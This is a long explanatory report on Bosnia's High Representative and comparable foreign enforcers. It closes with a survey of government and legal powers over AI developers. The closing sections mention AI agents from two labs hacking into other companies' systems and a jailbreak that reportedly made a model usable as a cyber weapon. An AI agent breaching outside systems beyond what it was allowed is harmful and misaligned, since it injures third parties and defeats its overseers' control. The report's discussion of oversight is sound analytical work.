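The talks achieved their immediate aim without a decree. Dodik might have offered less if annulment had been impossible, so it is hard to know how much Inzko's threat contributed. But an EU official settled the dispute, negotiating over institutions that a High Representative had created. Dodik had gained a hearing for his complaints by threatening a referendum.

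In September 2016, Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, held a referendum on the Entity's national holiday, even though the Constitutional Court had ruled against the holiday and suspended the vote. Valentin Inzko, the High Representative, did not annul the referendum. The main penalty came from the United States, which imposed sanctions in January 2017.

### Making defiance a crime

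The dispute over Christian Schmidt began before he took office. The Steering Board chose him on 27 May 2021 despite Russia's objections. According to MIA's *High Representative Christian Schmidt leaving Bosnia, says German paper* (2026), Russia considered the appointment illegitimate because the Security Council had taken part in appointing his predecessors but not him, and it froze its participation in the board. In July 2021 Russia and China proposed a Security Council resolution that would have closed the Office of the High Representative a year later. Only they voted for it, and the other thirteen members abstained.

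The legal requirements for appointing a High Representative remain unsettled. Annex 10 says the appointment should be consistent with relevant Security Council resolutions, which does not clearly require the Council to approve each person. Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, suggests in its *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) asking the UN's lawyers whether an appointment needs the Council's endorsement, a unanimous Steering Board or the consent of the Bosnian parties. The UN handled the matter awkwardly. When Guterres (2025) forwarded one of Schmidt's reports in *Letter dated 1 May 2025 from the Secretary-General*, he added that not all Council members acknowledged the High Representative.

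In June 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly passed two laws. One stopped the Entity's official gazette from publishing the High Representative's decisions, and the other barred authorities in the Entity from applying Constitutional Court rulings. Schmidt annulled both on 1 July. He also amended the state criminal code so that an official who failed to carry out a High Representative's decision could go to prison for six months to five years. Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, signed the decrees putting the annulled laws into force anyway.

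Schmidt created a criminal offence and left enforcement to Bosnian prosecutors and judges, instead of trying to dismiss Dodik directly. This gave Dodik a trial and an appeal, which the officials dismissed in 2004 never had. It also spared Schmidt from needing foreign governments to support a dismissal.

Prosecutors charged Dodik in August 2023. On 26 February 2025 the state court sentenced him to a year in prison and banned him from political office for six years. The assembly responded the next day with laws barring the state's courts, prosecutors and police from operating in Republika Srpska. The Constitutional Court suspended these laws and later struck them down.

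The state's own police were also limited in what they could enforce. In March 2025 prosecutors ordered Dodik's arrest on a new charge of attacking the constitutional order. State police tried to detain him in East Sarajevo in April, but left without him when armed police from Republika Srpska stood in their way. The EU force, which had just received its reinforcements, did not arrest him either. Dodik kept travelling abroad until July, when he appeared before the prosecutors voluntarily and the court lifted the warrant.

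Dodik's conviction, by contrast, took effect. An appeal panel confirmed it on 1 August, as Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records, and the Central Election Commission then ended his presidency. The court later let him pay a fine instead of going to prison. His party kept the post when Siniša Karan, who promised to continue Dodik's policies, narrowly won the early election in November. The commission annulled the results at 136 polling stations because of irregularities, but Karan narrowly won again after a partial rerun in February 2026.

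### Washington lifts its sanctions

Republika Srpska's leaders retreated in October 2025, and the order of events suggests a bargain with Washington. On 17 October the United States lifted sanctions on four of Dodik's associates. The next day the assembly appointed an acting president, thereby accepting that Dodik had lost the post, and repealed several of the laws that had challenged the state. On 29 October the United States lifted sanctions on Dodik, his family, his allies and the companies connected to them.

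American diplomats at the Security Council called this a "responsive measure" to the assembly's steps and acknowledged months of discreet diplomacy beforehand. They also said the United States was no longer pursuing "nation-building or heavy-handed international intervention".

The case for the bargain is that sanctions are meant to change behaviour, and a government that never lifts them gives its target no reason to comply. The assembly did repeal the laws, and according to Security Council Report, the American approach appears to have reduced tensions. But the United States gave up its main means of pressure in return for steps that Republika Srpska could reverse. Dodik soon called for the Entity to take back powers over the army, border police, intelligence and taxes.

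Republika Srpska's leaders also began to lobby the United States, the High Representative's most important backer, directly. Dodik visited Washington in February 2026 to seek support for defining the Entity's status. The Entity's authorities hired a Canadian lobbying firm, and Bosnia's foreign minister told the Security Council that the contract named independence as the ultimate goal. This strategy makes sense against an enforcer with no force of its own, because winning over one backer can achieve more than persuading the enforcer.

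American policy could change again. In March 2026, members of Congress from both parties asked the administration to reimpose the sanctions. The High Representative's backers are probably less likely to act than they were, but nobody knows whether the chance is now low enough to make open defiance worthwhile.

### Why Schmidt left

On 11 May 2026 the OHR announced that Schmidt was leaving after nearly five years. Its statement, *Christian Schmidt concludes his mandate as High Representative for Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), called this a "personal decision". But according to MIA's summary, the German newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung reported that the United States had pressed for months for Schmidt to go and wanted a successor who would be easier to manage. When the news agency Hina asked about the report, the OHR said it had nothing to add.

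The two accounts can both be true, since Schmidt could have decided to resign because an important government wanted him to. The timing favours the newspaper's account, because Schmidt had hoped to leave when Bosnia met the conditions for closing the office, and it was far from meeting them. The statement also stressed that a "unified international community" remained indispensable, which suggests that unity was a problem.

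American diplomats were more polite in public. At the Security Council on 12 May, the US representative praised Schmidt's work but said that success meant leaving a successor with "a far more limited set of responsibilities". The United Nations' *Bosnia and Herzegovina Must Choose between Strong Institutions, Stagnation, High Representative Says* records her saying that the United States wanted a successor by June and had its own candidates in mind "if need be". American pressure probably played a part in Schmidt's departure, though none of this proves that Washington forced him out.

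### Rival candidates

Choosing a new High Representative proved harder than getting the incumbent to leave. At the Steering Board's meeting in early June, the United States insisted on Antonio Zanardi Landi, an Italian diplomat. Italy and Washington's traditional partners outside Europe supported him, according to Spahic's *Europe and US clash over name* (2026). France and Britain, with German support, wanted the French diplomat René Troccaz, according to Federalna's *Sutra nova sjednica Vijeća za provedbu mira o izboru visokog predstavnika* (2026). After the meeting failed, Rathfelder wrote in *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (2026) that Donald Trump intended to reconsider American support for Bosnia.

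The candidates stood for somewhat different ideas of the job. Washington wanted the next High Representative to hand responsibility to local leaders. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wanted a European who could help Bosnia move towards EU membership, while Britain's Europe minister expected someone with full powers. But these aims overlapped a good deal. Kallas also said that the final measure of a High Representative's success would be the day nobody needed the office. The governments agreed that the OHR should eventually close, so much of the dispute was about who would control it until then.

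On 30 June the board's ambassadors appointed Louis Crishock, Schmidt's American deputy, as acting High Representative from 1 July. OHR's *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026) set a goal of choosing a permanent successor by 14 July. The board met that day but did not choose one. Oslobođenje's *Hoće li biti postignut dogovor o novom visokom predstavniku?* (2026) reported that attention had by then moved to two other candidates, Maurizio Massari of Italy and Peter Sorensen of Denmark, but neither secured an agreement.

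After a two-day meeting of the board's political directors, Crishock said on 2 December that consultations on the appointment were continuing and that the board could make it between its regular meetings, according to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026). He would stay and exercise the full mandate until then. The dispute has therefore put an American in charge of the OHR for the first time, even though Washington's preferred candidate has not won.

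In 2021 the board appointed Schmidt over the objections of Russia, which had no troops in Bosnia and paid only a small part of the office's budget. In 2026, by contrast, neither the United States nor the Europeans were willing to go ahead without the other. The United States had the sanctions that Republika Srpska feared most, and the Europeans supplied most of the soldiers and money, as well as the prospect of EU membership. The board can act even if some members object, but it needs the support of those that can make its decisions effective.

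The board tried to prevent the vacancy from weakening earlier decisions. Its June statement promised Crishock "explicit political authority" to uphold them if anyone challenged them. Dodik had already said in May that he expected the Security Council to annul everything Schmidt had done. In July Dragan Čović, leader of the HDZ BiH, said that the most realistic course would be to set aside all High Representatives' decisions, even though his party had been one of the main beneficiaries of Schmidt's changes to the Federation's constitution.

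Crishock has the same legal powers as a permanent High Representative and has said he would use them if necessary. But he works under the board's political guidance and holds the post only until its members agree on someone else. He would take a considerable risk by imposing a law that either Washington or the main European governments opposed. Šajinović (2026) argues in *OHR bez visokog predstavnika, nema dogovora o nasljedniku* that even a new High Representative will have no real power without joint support.

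### What still worked during the dispute

Governments can disagree about who should be High Representative, or whether there should be one, and still agree on preventing violence. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia* (2026) reports that the Council voted unanimously on 30 October 2026 to renew the EU force and the NATO presence for another year. Russia and China voted to keep foreign soldiers in Bosnia even though they want the Office of the High Representative to close.

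The Council's agreement to renew the force does less to support the High Representative than to keep the peace. Since 2021, according to Security Council Report's *What's In Blue* (2025), Council members have made a practice of holding the autumn debate, when they renew the force, without a briefing. Schmidt did not speak at the October 2025 debate. Beta Briefing's *U.N. Security Council Extends Eufor’s Mandate by a Year* (2025) attributes this to Russia, which did not recognise him, being in the chair. Whatever the reason, diplomats kept the vote on the force separate from the dispute over the High Representative's office.

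Most Security Council members still backed the OHR at the October 2026 debate, and only Russia and China questioned its existence, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026). The American ambassador supported Crishock's efforts to have local leaders gradually take on more responsibility.

Dodik's removal is stronger evidence that the High Representative's authority did not depend entirely on outsiders. Bosnian prosecutors brought the case, Bosnian judges convicted him and a Bosnian commission took away his office, all while Russia and China denied that Schmidt was High Representative. Once Schmidt had added the offence to the criminal code, enforcing it no longer required daily support from abroad, and it remained in force after he left.

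Outside support still mattered at two points. The state police could not arrest Dodik against armed resistance, and his allies accepted the loss of his office only as Washington was lifting its sanctions. A court or a High Representative can legally end a politician's mandate, but both need the losing side to give way. The conviction succeeded partly because the election commission could call a new election, which gave Dodik's party a way to keep the presidency without him.

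Schmidt's one-day suspension of a veto in the Federation in April 2023 needed even less foreign help. The lower-house majority that had to carry out the decision wanted it, so nobody had to send soldiers or threaten sanctions. The High Representative depends most on outside support when the people who have to carry out a decision oppose it and control their own police, as Republika Srpska's leaders do.

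Open confrontation also became less common during the vacancy, although a divided board might have been expected to encourage it. The OHR told the Security Council that direct challenges to the constitutional order were less pronounced between April and October 2026 than in early 2025. Republika Srpska's leaders had just obtained relief from sanctions and hoped for more from Washington, so they had good reason to avoid a crisis. They could also obstruct the state more quietly by boycotting parliament, which is much harder to punish than signing an annulled law.

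The calm may not last. By early December Republika Srpska's assembly had demanded that the foreign judges leave the Constitutional Court and had decided to withdraw the Entity's broadcaster, RTRS, from the national public broadcasting system. The state broadcaster was close to shutting down, partly because RTRS had withheld licence-fee revenue that courts had ordered it to hand over. When reporters asked about these decisions on 2 December, Crishock replied that only Bosnia's parliament could change the constitution and that RTRS could not use legal changes to escape court judgments. Schmidt had annulled the assembly's two laws within a fortnight in 2023, but Crishock did not announce an annulment. He may have been right to leave the matter to parliament and the courts, but this was also the response least likely to require Washington and the Europeans to agree.

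## Did other external enforcers fare differently?

Foreign governments have appointed enforcers in other divided places, and one Bosnian district had its own enforcer. Two of these bodies have closed and a third has suspended its work, while the Office of the High Representative is still open. A fourth arrangement, in Cyprus, led to an invasion by one of the countries that had promised to protect the settlement.

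| Enforcer | Who appointed it | What it could do | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brčko Supervisor, from 1997 | The Peace Implementation Council's Steering Board, under an arbitral award | Make law for one district, give orders to both Entities | Suspended its work in 2012 but kept its powers |
| Kosovo's International Civilian Representative, 2008–2012 | Governments that supported Kosovo's independence | Annul laws, sanction officials | Closed when those governments judged the task complete |
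| Northern Ireland's Independent Monitoring Commission, 2004–2011 | Britain and Ireland, with one American nominee | Report and recommend | Closed by agreement of the two governments |
| Cyprus's guarantor states, from 1960 | Britain, Greece and Turkey, by treaty | Consult each other, then act alone if they disagreed | Turkey invaded in 1974, but the treaty never formally ended |

### Brčko

The negotiators at Dayton could not agree which Entity should have Brčko, a river port on the narrow strip of land that joins the two halves of Republika Srpska, so they left the question to arbitration. Serb forces had driven out most of the town's Bosniaks and Croats during the war. The Brcko Arbitral Tribunal (1997) let Republika Srpska keep the town for the time being but put it under an international Supervisor. The Steering Board arranged the Supervisor's appointment a few weeks later.

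In 1998 the Brčko Arbitral Tribunal gave Republika Srpska a year to prove that it would let displaced people return. In *Arbitral Tribunal for Dispute over Inter-Entity Boundary in Brcko Area, Final Award* (1999), the tribunal concluded that Republika Srpska had failed. About 26,000 displaced Serbs were living in Brčko, mostly in other people's homes, and one local official knew of only nine who had gone back to the Federation in two years. An estimated 9,000 Bosniaks and Croats had applied to return to Brčko, but very few had returned.

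The tribunal made the whole Brčko district formally part of both Entities' territory but let neither govern it. The district has its own assembly, courts and police. The Supervisor prepared its statute and appointed its first judges, and its laws needed the Supervisor's approval. The Supervisor also appointed the assembly's members until residents first elected them in 2004.

The award also included an unusual penalty. If one Entity seriously obstructed the new district, the tribunal could give the whole district to the other. Foreign soldiers might have had to police the transfer, but the obstructing Entity would have lost something it badly wanted to a rival eager to take it. The tribunal never imposed this penalty.

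On 31 August 2012 the Supervisor, the American diplomat Roderick Moore, suspended his functions in the district. According to OHR's *Brčko Supervisor Roderick Moore Suspends Functions* (2012), he no longer intended to issue binding orders or mediate disputes, but he kept his title and all his legal authority. He acknowledged that poverty, unemployment and corruption remained. Supervision had failed to stop the corruption, and foreign governments had little interest in trying harder.

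The award is still controversial. In 2025 Republika Srpska bought a derelict casino, known as the "Serbian House", in the district, and critics said this put the award at risk. OHR's *Brčko District Supervisor Crishock Insists on Full and Faithful Implementation* (2026) records that Crishock, by then the Supervisor, welcomed a promise by the district's leaders to resolve the dispute and noted that only the tribunal and its presiding arbitrator could rule on a violation. Federalna's *Krug 99* (2026) reports that speakers at a meeting in Sarajevo in June 2026 accused the Entities of regaining influence through Entity citizenship and special ethnic votes. The district's mayor denied this the next day.

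Local leaders have nevertheless governed Brčko for fourteen years, after fifteen years of close supervision. This is some evidence that politicians who get used to decrees can learn to manage without them, but it is not conclusive because the Supervisor could still return.

### Kosovo

Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in February 2008 and accepted a plan by the UN envoy Martti Ahtisaari that guaranteed its Serb minority seats in parliament and extensive local powers. Governments that supported independence formed a steering group and appointed the Dutch diplomat Pieter Feith to oversee the plan. According to Brajshori's *ICO Exit From Kosovo Step Towards Integration*, Feith was the final authority on what the plan meant and could annul laws that broke it. His power to interpret the plan closely resembles the High Representative's power under Article V of Annex 10. But the plan also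 expressly gave him the power to annul laws, which avoided Bosnia's long argument about whether interpretation includes the power to make law.

Feith never vetoed a law or dismissed an official, partly because doing so would have suggested that Kosovo was not really independent. He was also in a weak position because Serbia rejected the plan and the Security Council had not approved it. Seven months after independence, Crisis Group's *Kosovo’s Fragile Transition* (2008) called his office "a shell".

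The office closed in September 2012. In ECFR's *« L’indépendance conditionnelle » du Kosovo*, Feith recommends it as a model because it had a time-bound mandate and respected local ownership. He was judging his own work, and the mandate was only loosely time-bound. The plan required a first review within two years but set no closing date, so the steering group decided when Kosovo had done enough for the office to close.

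On paper this is quite close to Bosnia's conditions for closing the OHR, but the local politics were very different. Kosovo's Albanian leaders had the votes to pass most of the required laws, and closing the office completed the independence they wanted. Bosnia's parties disagree about whether the OHR should close.

The Serb-majority north still had not accepted the plan when the office closed. Serb officials there resigned from Kosovo's institutions in November 2022, and in September 2023 armed Serbs killed a police officer in the village of Banjska. NATO troops had stayed in Kosovo throughout.

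### Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 was a power-sharing pact between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. By October 2002 the joint government had collapsed. Paramilitary groups, including the Irish Republican Army (IRA), were still armed and active, and unionists refused to govern with Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, while the IRA remained so. Britain suspended the assembly and governed from London.

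Britain and Ireland then created a commission to report on the paramilitaries. Its four members were a former Northern Irish politician, a retired Irish civil servant, a retired British police officer and a former deputy director of the CIA. In its final report, the Independent Monitoring Commission (2011) explains that it had to report every six months, and that both governments had to publish these reports and could not delay them. It had access to secret intelligence and met hundreds of people, including victims and paramilitaries, whose identities it could protect because it had legal immunity. The commission cost about £860,000 a year.

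The commission made 23 formal recommendations in its first two years, but others had to act on them. After the commission's first report, in April 2004, the British government withdrew assembly funding from Sinn Féin and from a small party linked to a loyalist paramilitary group. Sinn Féin argued that the commission had no basis in the Good Friday Agreement and existed to give unionists political cover. It repeated this complaint in Phoblacht's *Monitoring Commission will not be missed as final report heralds closure* (2011). Sinn Féin also went to court, but in January 2007 the High Court in London endorsed the commission's methods.

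Paramilitaries shot or assaulted about four people a week in the commission's first year, and about a third of that rate in the last six months it covered. The IRA gave up its weapons in 2005, and the joint government returned in 2007. The UK government's *Written Ministerial Statement final report of the Independent Monitoring Commission* credits the commission with "a significant part" in these changes, though a government is likely to praise a body it created. The IRA's leaders had been moving away from violence for years, and a different commission handled the weapons. The monitors most plausibly contributed by giving unionists an account of the IRA that came from neither Sinn Féin nor London.

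The two governments closed the commission in 2011, even though it had just warned that dissident republicans were a greater threat to the police than in 2004. In August 2015 the murder of a former IRA member in Belfast revived the question of whether the IRA still existed. That November the governments agreed to create another four-member body to report on the paramilitaries, and it began work in 2017.

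The joint government collapsed again in January 2017, this time after a scandal over subsidies for renewable heating, which a report on paramilitaries could not resolve. Britain and Ireland returned to hosting talks, as they had done repeatedly since 1998. *Bumps in the Road Ahead*, by McCulloch and McEvoy, quotes an Irish official as saying, "I don't think we have an exit strategy". The commission could leave partly because the two governments that backed it remained involved.

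### Cyprus

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, its constitution gave the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president vetoes over important decisions. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the settlement under a treaty that ruled out both partition and union with another country. The three guarantors were to consult each other if the settlement broke down. If they couldn't agree, each reserved the right to act alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring what the treaty had created.

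The power-sharing lasted three years. In late 1963 the president, Archbishop Makarios, proposed abolishing the vetoes. Fighting broke out, and Turkish Cypriots left the government. The guarantors never agreed on how to restore power-sharing. On 15 July 1974 the military government in Athens organised a coup against Makarios and installed a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey asked Britain to intervene jointly, Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July.

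The coup collapsed within days, and Makarios's constitutional deputy took over. Whether or not the landing was justified, the treaty now provided much less basis for using force. But in August Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island. Its troops are still there, supporting a state that only Turkey recognises.

Greece and Turkey had the stake in the outcome that Walter wanted guarantors to have, but each cared more about its own community than about the joint government. *Outside Options*, a study of power-sharing after civil wars, argues that even the prospect of foreign intervention can undermine a settlement, because a change in the support either side expects also changes what it could gain by fighting. Cyprus fits this argument well, since both communities could hope for more from a foreign army than from a compromise.

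### Which designs made it easier to leave?

McCulloch and McEvoy interviewed about twenty officials and mediators who had worked on power-sharing in Northern Ireland, Bosnia and elsewhere. They distinguish a "light touch", such as hosting talks, from a "heavy hand", such as imposing decisions. They find a tension between ending a crisis quickly and preparing local leaders to manage alone. McEvoy (2013) had argued earlier that outsiders are less effective at making power-sharing a habit when they are inconsistent and coercive and one group feels threatened.

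The offices in Kosovo and Northern Ireland support this view, since both closed and neither annulled a law or dismissed anyone. Brčko does not support it, because its Supervisor ruled very forcefully and still stepped back from governing.

A narrow task may matter more than light enforcement. Brčko provides the best comparison because it had the same war, political parties and Steering Board as the rest of Bosnia. The board missed its own dates for closing the OHR but did suspend supervision in Brčko. However, Brčko is also tiny, neither Entity can veto its laws, and each Entity had reason to fear losing it. Any of these differences could explain the result.

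Two other explanations, size and prior violence, are easier to check across the cases. The figures are approximate.

| | Population | Deaths in the preceding conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brčko | 80,000 | Part of Bosnia's total | Supervision suspended |
| Cyprus | 570,000 | Several hundred | Invasion and partition |
| Kosovo | 1.8 million | 13,000 | Office closed, north still disputed |
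| Northern Ireland | 1.8 million | 3,500 | Commission closed, a similar one created later |
| Bosnia | 3.5 million | 100,000 | OHR still open |

Bosnia was the largest and most violent case, which may be why its enforcer has found it hardest to leave. But being small and relatively peaceful did not guarantee success. Cyprus had far fewer people than Kosovo and the least prior bloodshed, and it had the worst result.

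Cyprus also shows that a narrow task restrains an enforcer only if somebody else can hold the enforcer to it. The guarantors could use force for only one purpose, but nobody else had the authority to decide whether they had achieved it. In Brčko, by contrast, the Steering Board could end the Supervisor's mandate, and only the tribunal could transfer the district.

None of the four arrangements began with a closing date, so the case for a fixed end is weaker than Feith's account suggests. Geidt's plan for a last High Representative with a clear deadline would be a new experiment. In Kosovo, it helped that the people who had to meet the conditions also wanted the office to close.

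The Northern Irish commission is the one good example of separating fact-finding from punishment. The separation made its findings harder to dismiss as an excuse for a penalty, although Sinn Féin dismissed them anyway. Brčko offers some further support, since the tribunal there, not the Supervisor, rules on whether anyone has violated the award. But the Northern Irish commission had an easier subject than the High Representative, because investigators can establish the facts of a murder, while responsibility for a political deadlock is usually a matter of opinion.

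None of these enforcers had disinterested backers. McCulloch and McEvoy say that none of the outside powers in their cases was neutral, and the governments behind Kosovo's office had openly taken Kosovo's side against Serbia. Britain and Ireland had different interests in Northern Ireland, much as Greece and Turkey did in Cyprus. But Britain and Ireland appointed the monitors together and had to agree to close the commission, whereas any guarantor of Cyprus could send troops by itself. Requiring backers to act jointly is safer when they might fight each other, but it also leads to deadlocks like the one that has left Bosnia without a permanent High Representative.

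Selection affects all these comparisons, because governments tend to close an office when they expect little trouble afterwards or want to announce a success. An orderly exit may therefore reflect the timing more than the office's design. Governments can also leave more easily when some outside presence remains. NATO soldiers stayed in Kosovo after Feith left, and Moore was still the High Representative's principal deputy after he stepped back in Brčko. *External Involvement in Peace Agreements* (Wolff, 2026) compared 286 agreements and found outside involvement more common where rivals share power. It also found that in Northern Ireland, intervention to keep people physically safe also helped power-sharing survive its crises.

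## Who can already intervene in an AI developer's decisions, and what has been proposed?

No outside body has general authority over what AI developers build or release. Several governments have narrower powers, which vary in strength as much as the enforcers' powers did in Brčko and Northern Ireland. Some laws only require developers to report what they are doing, others require audits, and a few officials can stop a release. The High Representative's most unusual power, deciding in the parties' place, has almost no equivalent in AI.

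### Making developers report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

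The state therefore enforces promises that the developer writes. This goes well beyond a voluntary commitment, although a developer can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The fine is the weaker part of the law, because a company that would make an extra $20 million by skipping a promised test would still keep $19 million if it were certain to be caught and fined once. The law therefore relies heavily on bad publicity.

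In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers of the same size. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 also forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause would have brought New York close to a power to block releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it out of the final law.

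### Bringing in auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to report and is the first state law to also require annual independent audits. The reporting duties start in 2027 and the audits in 2028, so no audits have been done under the law yet.

The federal government has relied on promises instead. In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, President Trump invited technology executives to the White House. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The pact provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight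 by company boards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it a self-regulatory framework.

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members.

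The accord itself had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that officials and the companies agreed on some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December.

| By the end of | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to check the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
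| December 2026 | Say when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The word "aim" in the last row comes from the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no deadline for publishing their findings. Northern Ireland's monitors had no power to punish anyone either, but two governments chose them and had to publish their reports. Under the accord, each developer hires its own auditor.

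The accord may still lead to firmer rules, because it refers to future "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Trump's adviser David Sacks said it showed the companies "accepting responsibility".

### When rivals agree to slow down

Promises between competitors also carry legal risk. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

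Public statements are rather weak evidence of such an agreement, since several executives can favour the same policy without promising each other anything. A real pact would be more exposed to an antitrust challenge. If two developers each promise to hold back a model as long as the other does, their customers wait longer for a better product, and agreements between competitors that have this effect are generally suspect under antitrust law. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

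Two AI companies may face less legal risk if a government orders both of them to wait than if they agree to wait, because each would be obeying the law. This gives AI developers a reason to want an outside enforcer. Bosnia's politicians never had that reason, because their parties could lawfully make any bargain they liked.

### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union has the most complete set of powers on paper. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or have independent experts do so, and it can ask for access to the source code.

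The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk that the tests revealed. It can also order the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, or to withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

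These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act, in force since 27 July, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not move the August 2026 date. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not known to have restricted or recalled a model.

A developer can also partly avoid the Commission's power by not offering a model in Europe. The Commission could fine the developer for breaking the rules on models it sells there, but could not stop it from training a dangerous model in the United States and using it internally.

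### The conditions on OpenAI

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, gained influence over the company's releases when it restructured in 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The attorneys general oversee charities and could have sued to block the change. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it, on several conditions.

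OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control of the business and can appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks and can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and can attend the company's board meetings as an observer.

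The attorneys general secured a committee's right to judge OpenAI's models, and could take the company to court if it broke the conditions. State lawyers therefore don't have to assess the dangers of a new model themselves, but the committee consists of OpenAI's own directors and depends on hearing about problems in time. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That doesn't show whether the committee knew, and the committee is not publicly known to have halted a release.

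The arrangement exists only because OpenAI was a charity that needed something from the two states, so it would also be hard to repeat. Anthropic has a trust that elects most of its board, but the company designed the trust itself.

### How Washington switched off two models

The US Commerce Department stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, using a law written for exports. Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The White House had also intervened in the deployment of an earlier Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that the administration had no specific authority for that intervention and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored it.

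In early June, Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework. Developers would give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order disclaimed any compulsory licensing. According to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have introduced licensing without an existing or new statute authorizing it.

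On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. The company therefore withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

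The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the flaw after an Amazon security researcher told him about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In Sacks's account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the jailbreak made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and acted only after Anthropic refused.

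Anthropic said the technique had revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic argued that almost no new model could be released if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The government had given the company only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging which account was right.

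The legal argument was easier to examine because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter was an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

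Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found several weak points. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the ban covered all foreigners. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Fable's users receive answers and never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls.

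The government's best reply is that foreign companies can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, as Anthropic has often complained. But the department's rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it. The department's reading was plausible enough that Anthropic obeyed at once, but it stretched the text about as much as the High Representative's lawyers stretched Annex 10. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

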